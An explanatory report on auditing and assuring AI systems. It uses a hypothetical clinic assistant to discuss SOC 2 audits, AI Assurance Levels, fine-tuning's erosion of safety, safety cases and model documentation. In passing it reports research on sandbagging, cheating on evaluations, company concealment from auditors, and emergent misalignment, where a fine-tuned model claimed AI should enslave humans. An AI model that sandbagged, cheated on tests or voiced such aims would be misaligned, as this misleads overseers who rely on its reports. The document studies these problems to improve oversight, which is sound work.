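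For METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the accounting firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which METR, an AI evaluator, runs its evaluations. Amazon Web Services hosts the platform, and Insight Assurance states that it did not evaluate Amazon's controls, an exclusion known as a carve-out. It concludes that METR's controls were suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments, provided that those controls worked and that Amazon applied the controls METR assumed it would.

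The condition about METR's own controls is there because this is a Type 1 report, which covers the design of controls on a single date, here 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Someone told only that a company "has a SOC 2 report" therefore doesn't know whether the auditor tested whether the controls worked.

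For Alder-Clinic, the carve-out wording might be: "We did not examine the laboratory's controls over Alder's training data, and our opinion assumes that they worked." The inclusive wording might be: "We also examined the laboratory's controls over Alder's training data, and they worked throughout the period." The inclusive version would tell the hospital more, but it would require the laboratory to cooperate with the software company's auditor. Anyone can download Alder, so the laboratory may have no contract with the software company and little reason to do so.

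If every company carves out its suppliers, the hospital has to collect a report from each of them and check that the reports cover the same period. A laboratory report covering the period to June can't support a software company report that covers September. US accountants also offer a cybersecurity examination in which a company can't carve out its suppliers, because its management is responsible for every control in its programme, including those its suppliers operate. That approach would suit the hospital's patients, because they have no reason to care which company's control failed.

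A company may also assume that its customers will operate certain controls, called complementary user entity controls, and it has to list any that its own control objectives depend on. For example, the Alder-Clinic report might state, "Our opinion assumes that hospital staff read every conversation marked urgent within ten minutes." If nobody at the hospital does this, the opinion doesn't cover how the hospital uses the product. Safety engineers call a condition like this an assumption of use. If the hospital's purchasing committee files the report unread, the nurses may not know that they are expected to read these conversations.

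SOC 2 reports are also easy to mistake for evidence about how a model behaves. OpenAI tells business customers on its *Trust Portal* that its SOC 2 Type 2 report covers its products and that an independent auditor has evaluated them, though it specifies that the evaluation was of its controls. SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A hospital could reasonably use such a report to decide whether to trust a supplier with patient data, but not whether to trust the model's advice about chest pain.

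### Using another auditor's work

An auditor can use another party's work as evidence instead of excluding it. When the work is another auditor's, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate whether it is adequate, and to be involved in it enough to accept responsibility for the whole conclusion. An auditor who brings in outside experts, such as biologists, also remains solely responsible for the conclusion, and if the report mentions the experts, its wording must not suggest otherwise. IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on using external experts, effective for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

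In a group financial audit, one firm typically audits the parent company while others audit some of its subsidiaries. Under international standards, the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole opinion and normally doesn't mention the other firms in the report. US standards also let the lead auditor divide the responsibility. The lead auditor then states in the report that another firm audited part of the group and how large that part was, for example 20% of total assets.

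Suppose the hospital's auditor wants to use the February biology test. If the auditor takes full responsibility, the report might read, "In our opinion, Alder-Clinic met the hospital's standards for emergencies and for dangerous biology." If the auditor divides responsibility, the report might add, "Another evaluator tested for dangerous biology, and our opinion on that subject relies solely on its report." Taking full responsibility gives the hospital one firm to hold to account, while dividing it shows who did the work. The added sentence would also lead a careful reader to the February report and show them that the evaluator had tested Alder instead of Alder-Clinic.

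Dividing responsibility works less well for AI than for accounts. A subsidiary's assets are a definite share of the group's, and the lead auditor can check the addition. But safe parts can combine into an unsafe product, so the biology test doesn't cover a definite share of Alder-Clinic's safety. If two evaluators each take responsibility for one part, nobody has vouched for the combination. An auditor who takes full responsibility for the product has to consider how its parts combine, so that approach is better for AI systems, provided the report also names who tested what.

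### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which adapt the idea of assurance levels to audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and written statements | Private capability tests, limited attacks on safeguards, interviews about governance | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
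| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several teams | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, matching the audited model to the deployed one | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
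| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; full access for several independently chosen teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

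The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can catch most deception, though Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on the auditors' conclusions when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for a company or country that would take any opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control for this level, and suggest it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

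In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and a few assessments had reached it. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with prompt and significant investment, but were uncertain about both. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

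They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year.

"Limited assurance" now has two meanings. An accountant who gives limited assurance under ISAE 3000 must evaluate whether the company's written statements about material matters are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. An AAL-1 auditor can accept more on trust, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. An AI auditor who offers "limited assurance" should therefore state which meaning applies.

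### How the late-2026 arrangements compare

The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have granted in recent months doesn't exactly match any one level. METR had roughly AAL-2 access for its November assessment of Anthropic. But it relied on the company's benchmark scores, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would have repeated some of the benchmarks, so in this respect METR's evidence was closer to AAL-1.

The employee-like access that METR's team now has could support AAL-2 work if METR uses it to check Anthropic's evidence directly. AAL-3 is harder to reach because it requires the authority to examine anything in the company, whereas Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment. It also requires an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The AAL-3 rule that someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit is easier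 to meet, since METR accepts free tokens but no payment.

In OpenAI's programme, Apollo's pilot is long enough for AAL-2 but too narrow, because an AAL-2 audit also examines company practices more broadly. Transluce's shorter pilot is typical of AAL-1 in length, but it examines the company's internal tests, which is characteristic of AAL-2. The forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 was therefore roughly right about access, but neither company's arrangements have yet produced a published audit that clearly meets the whole standard.

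### Do existing standards suffice for AI?

ISAE 3000 isn't specific to any subject, so an accountant could use it for an AI system today. Several of its rules would have made the misleading claims about Alder less likely. Before accepting an engagement, auditors consider whether the client means to attach the auditors' name to something inappropriate, and whether a client that wants a report on one programme is leaving out others with worse results. They also can't convey a conclusion through a symbol alone, so a "safety evaluated" badge would have to come with a written report that readers could easily find.

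The main obstacle is the criteria. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of what someone expects. An auditor can therefore check Alder-Clinic against the hospital's emergency standard, which defines an emergency, a miss and a limit, but can't check the claim "Alder-Clinic is safe" until someone defines "safe". Offering limited assurance doesn't solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other.

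Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Many AI measurements would fail this test. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted cheating, so two competent auditors could disagree that widely without either making a mistake. Criteria that specified how to count cheating would make the auditors agree, but the specified method could still be wrong.

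ISAE 3000 also lets a company write criteria for a particular engagement, as long as the result doesn't mislead the people who will use the report. An auditor could use the laboratory's own release policy as the criteria and conclude that the laboratory had followed it. That conclusion would mean little if the policy's requirements were weak. The completeness requirement offers some protection, because criteria aren't suitable if they omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect readers' decisions.

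Laws supply some criteria but cover some risks better than others. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the California and New York laws on frontier AI fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended AI behaviour. Neither law covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the EU's code of practice partly covers.

Sustainability reporting went through a similar debate. According to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*, 99% of the largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or national equivalents in 2021, but IAASB decided to replace it with a dedicated standard for sustainability. So a general standard can work for years and still be worth replacing. A dedicated AI standard would help with matters that ISAE 3000 doesn't address, such as how to identify the tested model or how much elicitation is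 enough. Clinicians, regulators and the public would still have to decide how many missed emergencies are too many, because an assurance standard governs how auditors work.

Existing standards are adequate for checking whether a company did what it said it would do, but much less so for checking whether those actions were enough.

### Can one level describe a whole audit?

Each AAL combines several things that can vary separately: how much of the company the auditor examined, how deep the access went, how long the work took, and whether the auditor considered deception. Brundage and colleagues say in summary that auditors are more confident in their conclusion at higher levels. That is true if the conclusion is always about the company's overall risk, but audits also reach narrower conclusions.

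An evaluator might report that the Alder laboratory's February checkpoint refused or wrongly answered 394 of 400 plain questions about pathogens. If the evaluator held the file and graded the answers carefully, they could be almost certain of this after two weeks, even though the work would rank no higher than AAL-1. An auditor might spend three years at AAL-3 examining whether the laboratory manages all its serious risks well, gather far more evidence, and still be less certain of the conclusion.

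This happens because a broad conclusion depends on many narrower ones. Suppose the auditor's overall conclusion holds only if 20 findings are all correct, and the auditor is 98% sure of each. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The auditor could have better evidence for each finding than the evaluator had for the biology test and still be less sure of the overall conclusion.

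There is still a good case for a single level. Insurers and purchasing committees want something they can compare quickly, and a report with 20 confidence ratings would be hard to use. A single level also makes it harder for a company to advertise a narrow result as if it covered everything. If the laboratory had to describe the biology test as AAL-1, readers would know that the evaluator had taken a good deal on trust. The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give for each level also state what the auditor examined, so their scheme doesn't require anyone to publish the level alone.

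ISAE 3000 already lets an auditor give a separate conclusion on each part of a claim, some with reasonable assurance and others with limited assurance. An AI auditor could do the same and publish an AAL for the whole engagement, since the AAL reflects how much the auditor would have noticed if the company had been careless or dishonest. The hospital's report might then read: "This was an AAL-1 engagement. In our opinion, Alder-Clinic met the emergency standard in September for patients who wrote in English. For patients who wrote in other languages, we did less work, and nothing we saw suggests that it failed the standard. We did not examine how the software company protects patients' data."

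## Do a base model's safety results survive fine-tuning?

An auditor who cites the February biology test in a report on Alder-Clinic needs to know whether Alder's results still held after the software company fine-tuned the model. Researchers have made many such before-and-after comparisons since 2023. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, but it sometimes leaves them unchanged and occasionally strengthens them. The auditor can't tell from the original model's test results which will happen.

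### How training on one task affects others

In fine-tuning, a developer takes example questions with the desired answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. Nothing in this sum refers to refusals, honesty or any other behaviour that the examples don't show. But the same weights produce all the model's answers, so a change that improves its replies about appointments can also alter its replies about poisons.

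Many developers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to do this, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which the software adds to an original weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r determines how many numbers the developer trains, and α scales the adapter's effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 (0.8% as many). The adapter can still affect every entry in the matrix.

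Two experiments suggest why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions and answers, then repeated the training with answers the model had written itself. The second version complied with far fewer harmful requests than the first, which suggests that the new content matters more than the process of training. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, replaced a fine-tuned model's weight changes with random changes of the same size. The real changes had raised the rate of apparently harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, but the random ones produced no detectable rise. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the size of the weight changes alone.

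### What carries over

Some facts about Alder are still true of Alder-Clinic. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. The laboratory's account of where it got Alder's training data is also as reliable as before, but it is incomplete for Alder-Clinic, which also learned from clinic conversations.

A fine-tuned model needs new tests of refusals, honesty, bias and calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Fine-tuning could make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate, and a test that scored only accuracy would miss this. Most of the studies below measured refusals or harmful answers, so the case for retesting bias and calibration depends more on how fine-tuning works than on measurements.

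### Measurements before and after

Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper made the problem widely known. They gave Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened the models' safety the most, but commonly used harmless datasets also weakened it.

Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject, including medicine and law. In 15 of them, the fine-tuned model scored lower on refusals than the original. Across the five model families and four ordinary tasks in *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. Both papers also present tools for repairing such damage, so the researchers had some reason to choose settings where it occurs.

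Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues got more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell. By the end, the two largest models, with 8 billion parameters each, were about as safe as at the start. One smaller model was safer and the other was less safe.

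Some of the apparent harm in that study came from the automatic judge. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer every prompt, including requests for dangerous information, with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought these models were dangerous rather than unable to give useful answers.

The language of the test can matter as much as the model. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, which they translated to cover nine languages. One of Google's Gemma models hardly changed when they trained and tested it in English, but when they did both in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before. The smallest model, from the Qwen family, became less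 compliant in most languages, possibly because training had damaged it. General ability didn't reliably predict these changes, since some models became more compliant while their scores on a knowledge test held steady or fell slightly.

Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, but detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose about as much when they left Korean out of the training data. An auditor who does less work on patients' other languages, as in the hospital's sample report, may therefore be checking least where fine-tuning has done the most harm.

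They also checked the classifier against people. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. Each found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

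Results also vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of harmful requests and the model from another complied with 82%. If the software company retrains Alder-Clinic with the same data and settings, the model's safety behaviour may still change.

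### Medical fine-tuning

Studies of medical models are the closest evidence for Alder-Clinic, and their findings conflict. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a general Llama model gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries. Two medical versions of the same model did so for 61.2% (UltraMedical) and 4.8%.

UltraMedical did well in another study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). It was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other families of medical models were less safe than theirs. The two studies tested different things and may have used different versions of UltraMedical. A hospital that had read only one of them could still have badly misjudged the model.

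Average scores can also hide a change in the kind of risk. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three medical models with three general ones. All six had average risk scores between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the medical models posed some types of risk less often. The paper suggests that part of this pattern arose because training on biomedical text taught models a confident tone, which displaced language about patients managing their own doses. Such a model might give fewer dangerous instructions about medicines but sound more certain than it should.

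*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, includes a more controlled comparison. It scored two Qwen3 models and versions of them fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score was 5.60 for the smaller model and 4.50 for its fine-tuned version, compared with 6.40 and 4.85 for the larger one. The larger model lost more, so choosing a bigger base model wouldn't have protected the company that fine-tuned it.

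### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can affect its behavior much more broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a result they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

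Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear to a similar degree when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it. They therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to "misaligned personas" and become stronger during such training. If bad examples strengthen a general character, the spread to other subjects is less surprising.

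Models with emergent misalignment typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests, according to Betley and colleagues. A company that reran only its refusal tests after fine-tuning could miss the misalignment.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but less common than the first result implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the 20% came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open-weight models, only two showed it in both training runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters, and three more showed it in one run.

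Researchers disagree about whether stopping fine-tuning early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues concluded from one Qwen model that it probably wouldn't. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models and found that in five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. But they counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant decline, so they could have missed a small one.

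It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from bad examples and how much from fine-tuning in general. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent responses, 54 (5.9%) were still misaligned, a rate comparable to those other researchers found after training on harmful data. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites research in which harmless versions of the same datasets did not cause comparable misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes part of the measured effect to superficial features of the data and to choices in the evaluation.

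A single misalignment rate is a poor summary of a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

The software company would have most reason to worry if its clinic conversations contained a lot of bad advice. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. They also cite research that mixed good and bad code, where the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. So a few mistakes in the clinic's transcripts probably wouldn't make Alder-Clinic broadly malicious, though the threshold may be lower for medical advice than for code. Adding some open questions on unrelated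 subjects to the retest would be an easy precaution.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although a person reading the training data would find no mention of cats.

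According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the traits in the study were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, and more research is needed on how complex traits might spread. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in the open-weight models they studied, subliminal learning depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They couldn't check whether this explains the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

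The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one of their experiments, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time when it had the same system prompt as in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate without any such training was 8.9%. An evaluator who tested that student without its usual prompt would have missed most of the change.

Subliminal learning is therefore a weak reason to expect harm from Alder-Clinic, but it affects what the company should record. If another model wrote some of the clinic conversations, the company should name that model, because reading the conversations may not reveal everything Alder-Clinic learns from them. The company should also test Alder-Clinic with the system prompt it will have in conversations with patients.

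### Adapters, compression and merging

An adapter makes it harder to identify the model. Suppose the software company supplies Alder's original weights with a separate adapter file. The hash of the weights would still match the one from the evaluator's February test, but the product would behave differently. The evaluator therefore needs to record the adapter's hash too, and state how strongly the software applies the adapter.

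When Nikkumbh and colleagues tested an adapter at a quarter of its normal strength, the share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged still rose by 4 points, and they detected no loss of general ability. The rise was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero after they subtracted the classifier's change on harmless prompts. So a weaker adapter may do less damage, but the company would have to test it.

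Compression can also weaken safeguards. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which storing weights with 2 bits each made models more vulnerable than storing them with 4 or 8. This result is a reason to retest heavily compressed models first, but it doesn't show that 4-bit versions are safe.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. An evaluator could have excellent results for each original model and still know little about the merged model, because nobody has tested it. The earlier results are useful mainly for choosing what to test in the merged model.

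### What developers document about derivative models

Developers who fine-tune a model often write less documentation than the original developer did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about 67% of which had a model card. When both a model and its derivative had one, the derivative's card was on average about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

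Derivatives also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. The list describes what the developer intends to support, and the model may still answer in other languages. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms, so even legal terms that should carry over from the parent may be wrong on the derivative's card.

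Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length and wording, not their accuracy, and a short card can be accurate. But *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and only 18% reported information about bias. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 model cards described the architecture, but safety information was frequently missing. Developers therefore document the properties that usually survive fine-tuning better than those that need a new test.

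Copying the parent's card creates the opposite problem. The derivative's card looks complete, but its safety results come from tests of another model. To prevent this, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard notice that would limit the safety results to the release and checkpoint described and require anyone who modifies the model to publish new evaluations. The notice is a sensible default, whatever the law requires of people who modify models, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

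### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. *TAIBOM* (2025) explains that the inventory gives each component's origin and dependencies and refers to known vulnerabilities. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, companies can search their inventories to see which products contain it.

An AI bill of materials extends a software inventory to models and datasets. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), it records where a model came from, its licences, the data its developers used and references to outside material, in a format that software can read. A model card, by contrast, mainly describes the model's behaviour and purpose. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX, an international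 standard for software inventories, to cover AI. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) reports a wider shift towards records that software can verify.

In the Alder case, such a record would have let the hospital search its inventory for Alder and find Alder-Clinic if the laboratory announced in July that some of its training data had been faulty. With only the model's name on record, the hospital might not have known that the announcement concerned its patient assistant.

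But a model's origin doesn't establish its behaviour. Fraser and colleagues' two models had compliance rates of 73% and 82%, yet their bills of materials would have been nearly identical because they had the same parent, data and settings. A customer could not have used those records to tell which model was safer, even if the records were accurate and digitally signed.

### The case against retesting everything

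Full retesting after every change would be wasteful. If a basic outside audit costs $300,000 or more, as Brundage and colleagues estimated for frontier companies, a small software company can't repeat one after every update. Expert graders are scarce, and some dangerous questions are too sensitive to share widely. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' larger models were about as safe after fine-tuning as before, so fully re-evaluating them would have been expensive and produced much the same results.

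Whether a change is too small to matter depends on how people will use the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* describes a rise in unsafe responses from 1.6% to 4.8% as a small regression. That rise would mean 3,200 more unsafe responses in 100,000 queries like those in the test. A hospital might find that unacceptable, while a company that used the model to sort invoices might reasonably ignore it.

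Developers can't reliably tell in advance which changes are unimportant. The subject of the training data, the size of the change to the weights and the model's general ability all predict this poorly. *SafeTune* recommends measuring the change in safety for each deployed checkpoint, and a short automatic test can do much of this measurement. Experts can then concentrate on testing models whose behaviour has changed and uses where mistakes are serious.

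### When to cite an upstream result

An evaluator can decide how to use a result about a parent model by asking what the result describes, whether fine-tuning could have changed that, and whether anyone has checked.

- **Cite it as evidence** if it concerns something that fine-tuning left unchanged, such as the source of the original training data. A result about behaviour also qualifies if someone has run the same test on the parent and on the derivative as deployed, and the difference is within a margin they chose beforehand.
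- **Cite it as background** if it concerns an identified parent and a relevant behaviour, but nobody has repeated the test on the derivative. The sentence that cites it should name the parent and state that the derivative is untested.
- **Leave it out** if nobody can identify the tested version, if a later test of the derivative contradicts it, or if readers would take it as a claim about the derivative whatever the wording.

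Bad upstream results deserve more weight than good ones. If an evaluator found that Alder revealed private information, the software company should assume that Alder-Clinic does too until a test shows otherwise. Fine-tuning might have fixed the fault, but an unnecessary test does much less harm than a leak of patients' records. A good result for Alder would not give the company a similarly strong reason to skip testing Alder-Clinic.

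For Alder-Clinic, these rules give the following results.

| Claim about Alder | Use in a report on Alder-Clinic | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a particular architecture | Evidence, if the company kept it | A check of the model's configuration |
| The laboratory removed pathogen research from its training data | Evidence about Alder's data, as strong as the laboratory's documents | Inspection of that data and the clinic conversations |
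| It refused or wrongly answered 394 of 400 pathogen questions | Background | The same questions put to Alder-Clinic |
| It refused harmful requests in English | Background for English, no support for other languages | Tests in every language patients use |
| It was "independently evaluated for safety" | Leave it out | Nothing, because the phrase is too vague to test |

The biology test shows how a retest can cost less than the original. Suppose again that 300 of the 394 results were refusals. The evaluator could put all 400 questions to Alder-Clinic, use software to identify the refusals and have people check a sample of them. If Alder-Clinic still refused the same 300 questions, biologists would need to grade only the other 100 answers. The 95% upper bound on how often fine-tuning removes a refusal to this kind of question would be just under 1%.

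If Alder-Clinic instead answered 30 of those 300 questions, biologists would have to grade those answers as well, because Alder's refusals in February did not show whether it could answer the questions correctly. The company would then need to either establish that the answers were harmless or repair the refusals and test the model again.

The hospital has no base-model result on medical advice to reuse, so it needs a new test of the fine-tuned model with the hospital's instructions and booking tool in place.

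## How should a safety case mark what it assumes?

Suppose the hospital runs that test and Alder-Clinic does well. Before patients use the assistant, the hospital must still combine the result with what it knows about the booking tool, its staff and the laboratory. A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can see where it is weak. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and frontier laboratories have recently begun to write them for models.

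The author starts from a top claim, such as "Alder-Clinic is safe enough to answer this hospital's patients", and divides it into sub-claims until each has direct evidence. Many engineers draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for each part.

| Part | GSN symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | Alder-Clinic meets the hospital's emergency standard |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about advice, bookings and privacy |
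| Evidence | Circle | The graded answers from the hospital's test |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Adult patients, September configuration |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Staff read every urgent conversation within ten minutes |
| Undeveloped claim | Diamond under the claim | The assistant is safe for patients who write in Portuguese |
| Claim supported in another case | Rectangle that also names the other case | Alder's training data contained no patient records |

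Context specifies what a claim is about. An assumption is a statement that the author treats as true without supporting it, so the conclusion may not hold if the assumption is false.

A diamond marks a claim that the author acknowledges still needs an argument. An author in a hurry could replace the diamond with an oval, which marks an assumption, and the diagram would look finished even though nothing about the assistant had changed. Each assumption should therefore come with the name of someone who can check it and a note on what happens if it is false.

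In GSN, an "away goal" is a claim supported in another case. It saves the hospital from copying the laboratory's whole argument, but the other case may contain little support. The hospital might cite the software company's case, which cites the laboratory's, where the claim about patient records is only an assumption. All three diagrams would be correctly drawn, but nobody would have any evidence for the claim. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard data format for safety cases, helps a little because it gives each claim a status, such as assumed, needing support, or cited from elsewhere.

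Neither the oval nor the diamond suits evidence that exists but readers can't see. For example, the contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix only as redacted. An author can at least name who has seen the missing material. Anthropic (2025) said in its pilot report on sabotage risk that METR and an internal stress-testing team had access to all the redacted text.

A good case also records the doubts that could undermine it, which safety engineers call defeaters. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a pilot finding that Alder-Clinic misses 5% of emergencies. Others concern the evidence, which may be wrong (the graders miscounted) or may not support the claim (every test question was in English). The 2021 version of GSN lets authors draw defeaters beside the claims they challenge.

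### Parts designed for an unknown car

A chip maker often designs a microcontroller before it knows which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". It works like this:

1. The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the part and what will surround it.
2. The supplier develops and checks the part against those assumptions, often with a certificate from an outside assessor.
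3. The supplier gives customers a list of the assumptions.
4. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle system, confirms that each assumption holds there.
5. If an assumption is false, somebody changes the part or the system, or shows that the mismatch doesn't matter.

Suppose a chip maker assumes that if its chip freezes, a separate circuit will restart it within 50 milliseconds. A carmaker wants to use the chip in a steering system that becomes dangerous if the chip stays frozen for more than 20 milliseconds. The chip's certificate is still accurate, because it only supports the claim that the chip is safe if the assumptions hold. But it doesn't cover this use until the carmaker fits a faster circuit.

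The laboratory could have published a similar list with Alder in March, without knowing who would download the model.

| The laboratory's assumption of use | Who can confirm it | Alder-Clinic at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody alters the weights | The software company | False since June |
| A filter screens questions about dangerous biology | The software company | Unknown, because the download includes no filter |
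| A clinician checks medical advice before anyone acts on it | The hospital | False, because patients read the answers directly |
| Users are adults | The hospital | False if the children's clinic uses the assistant |

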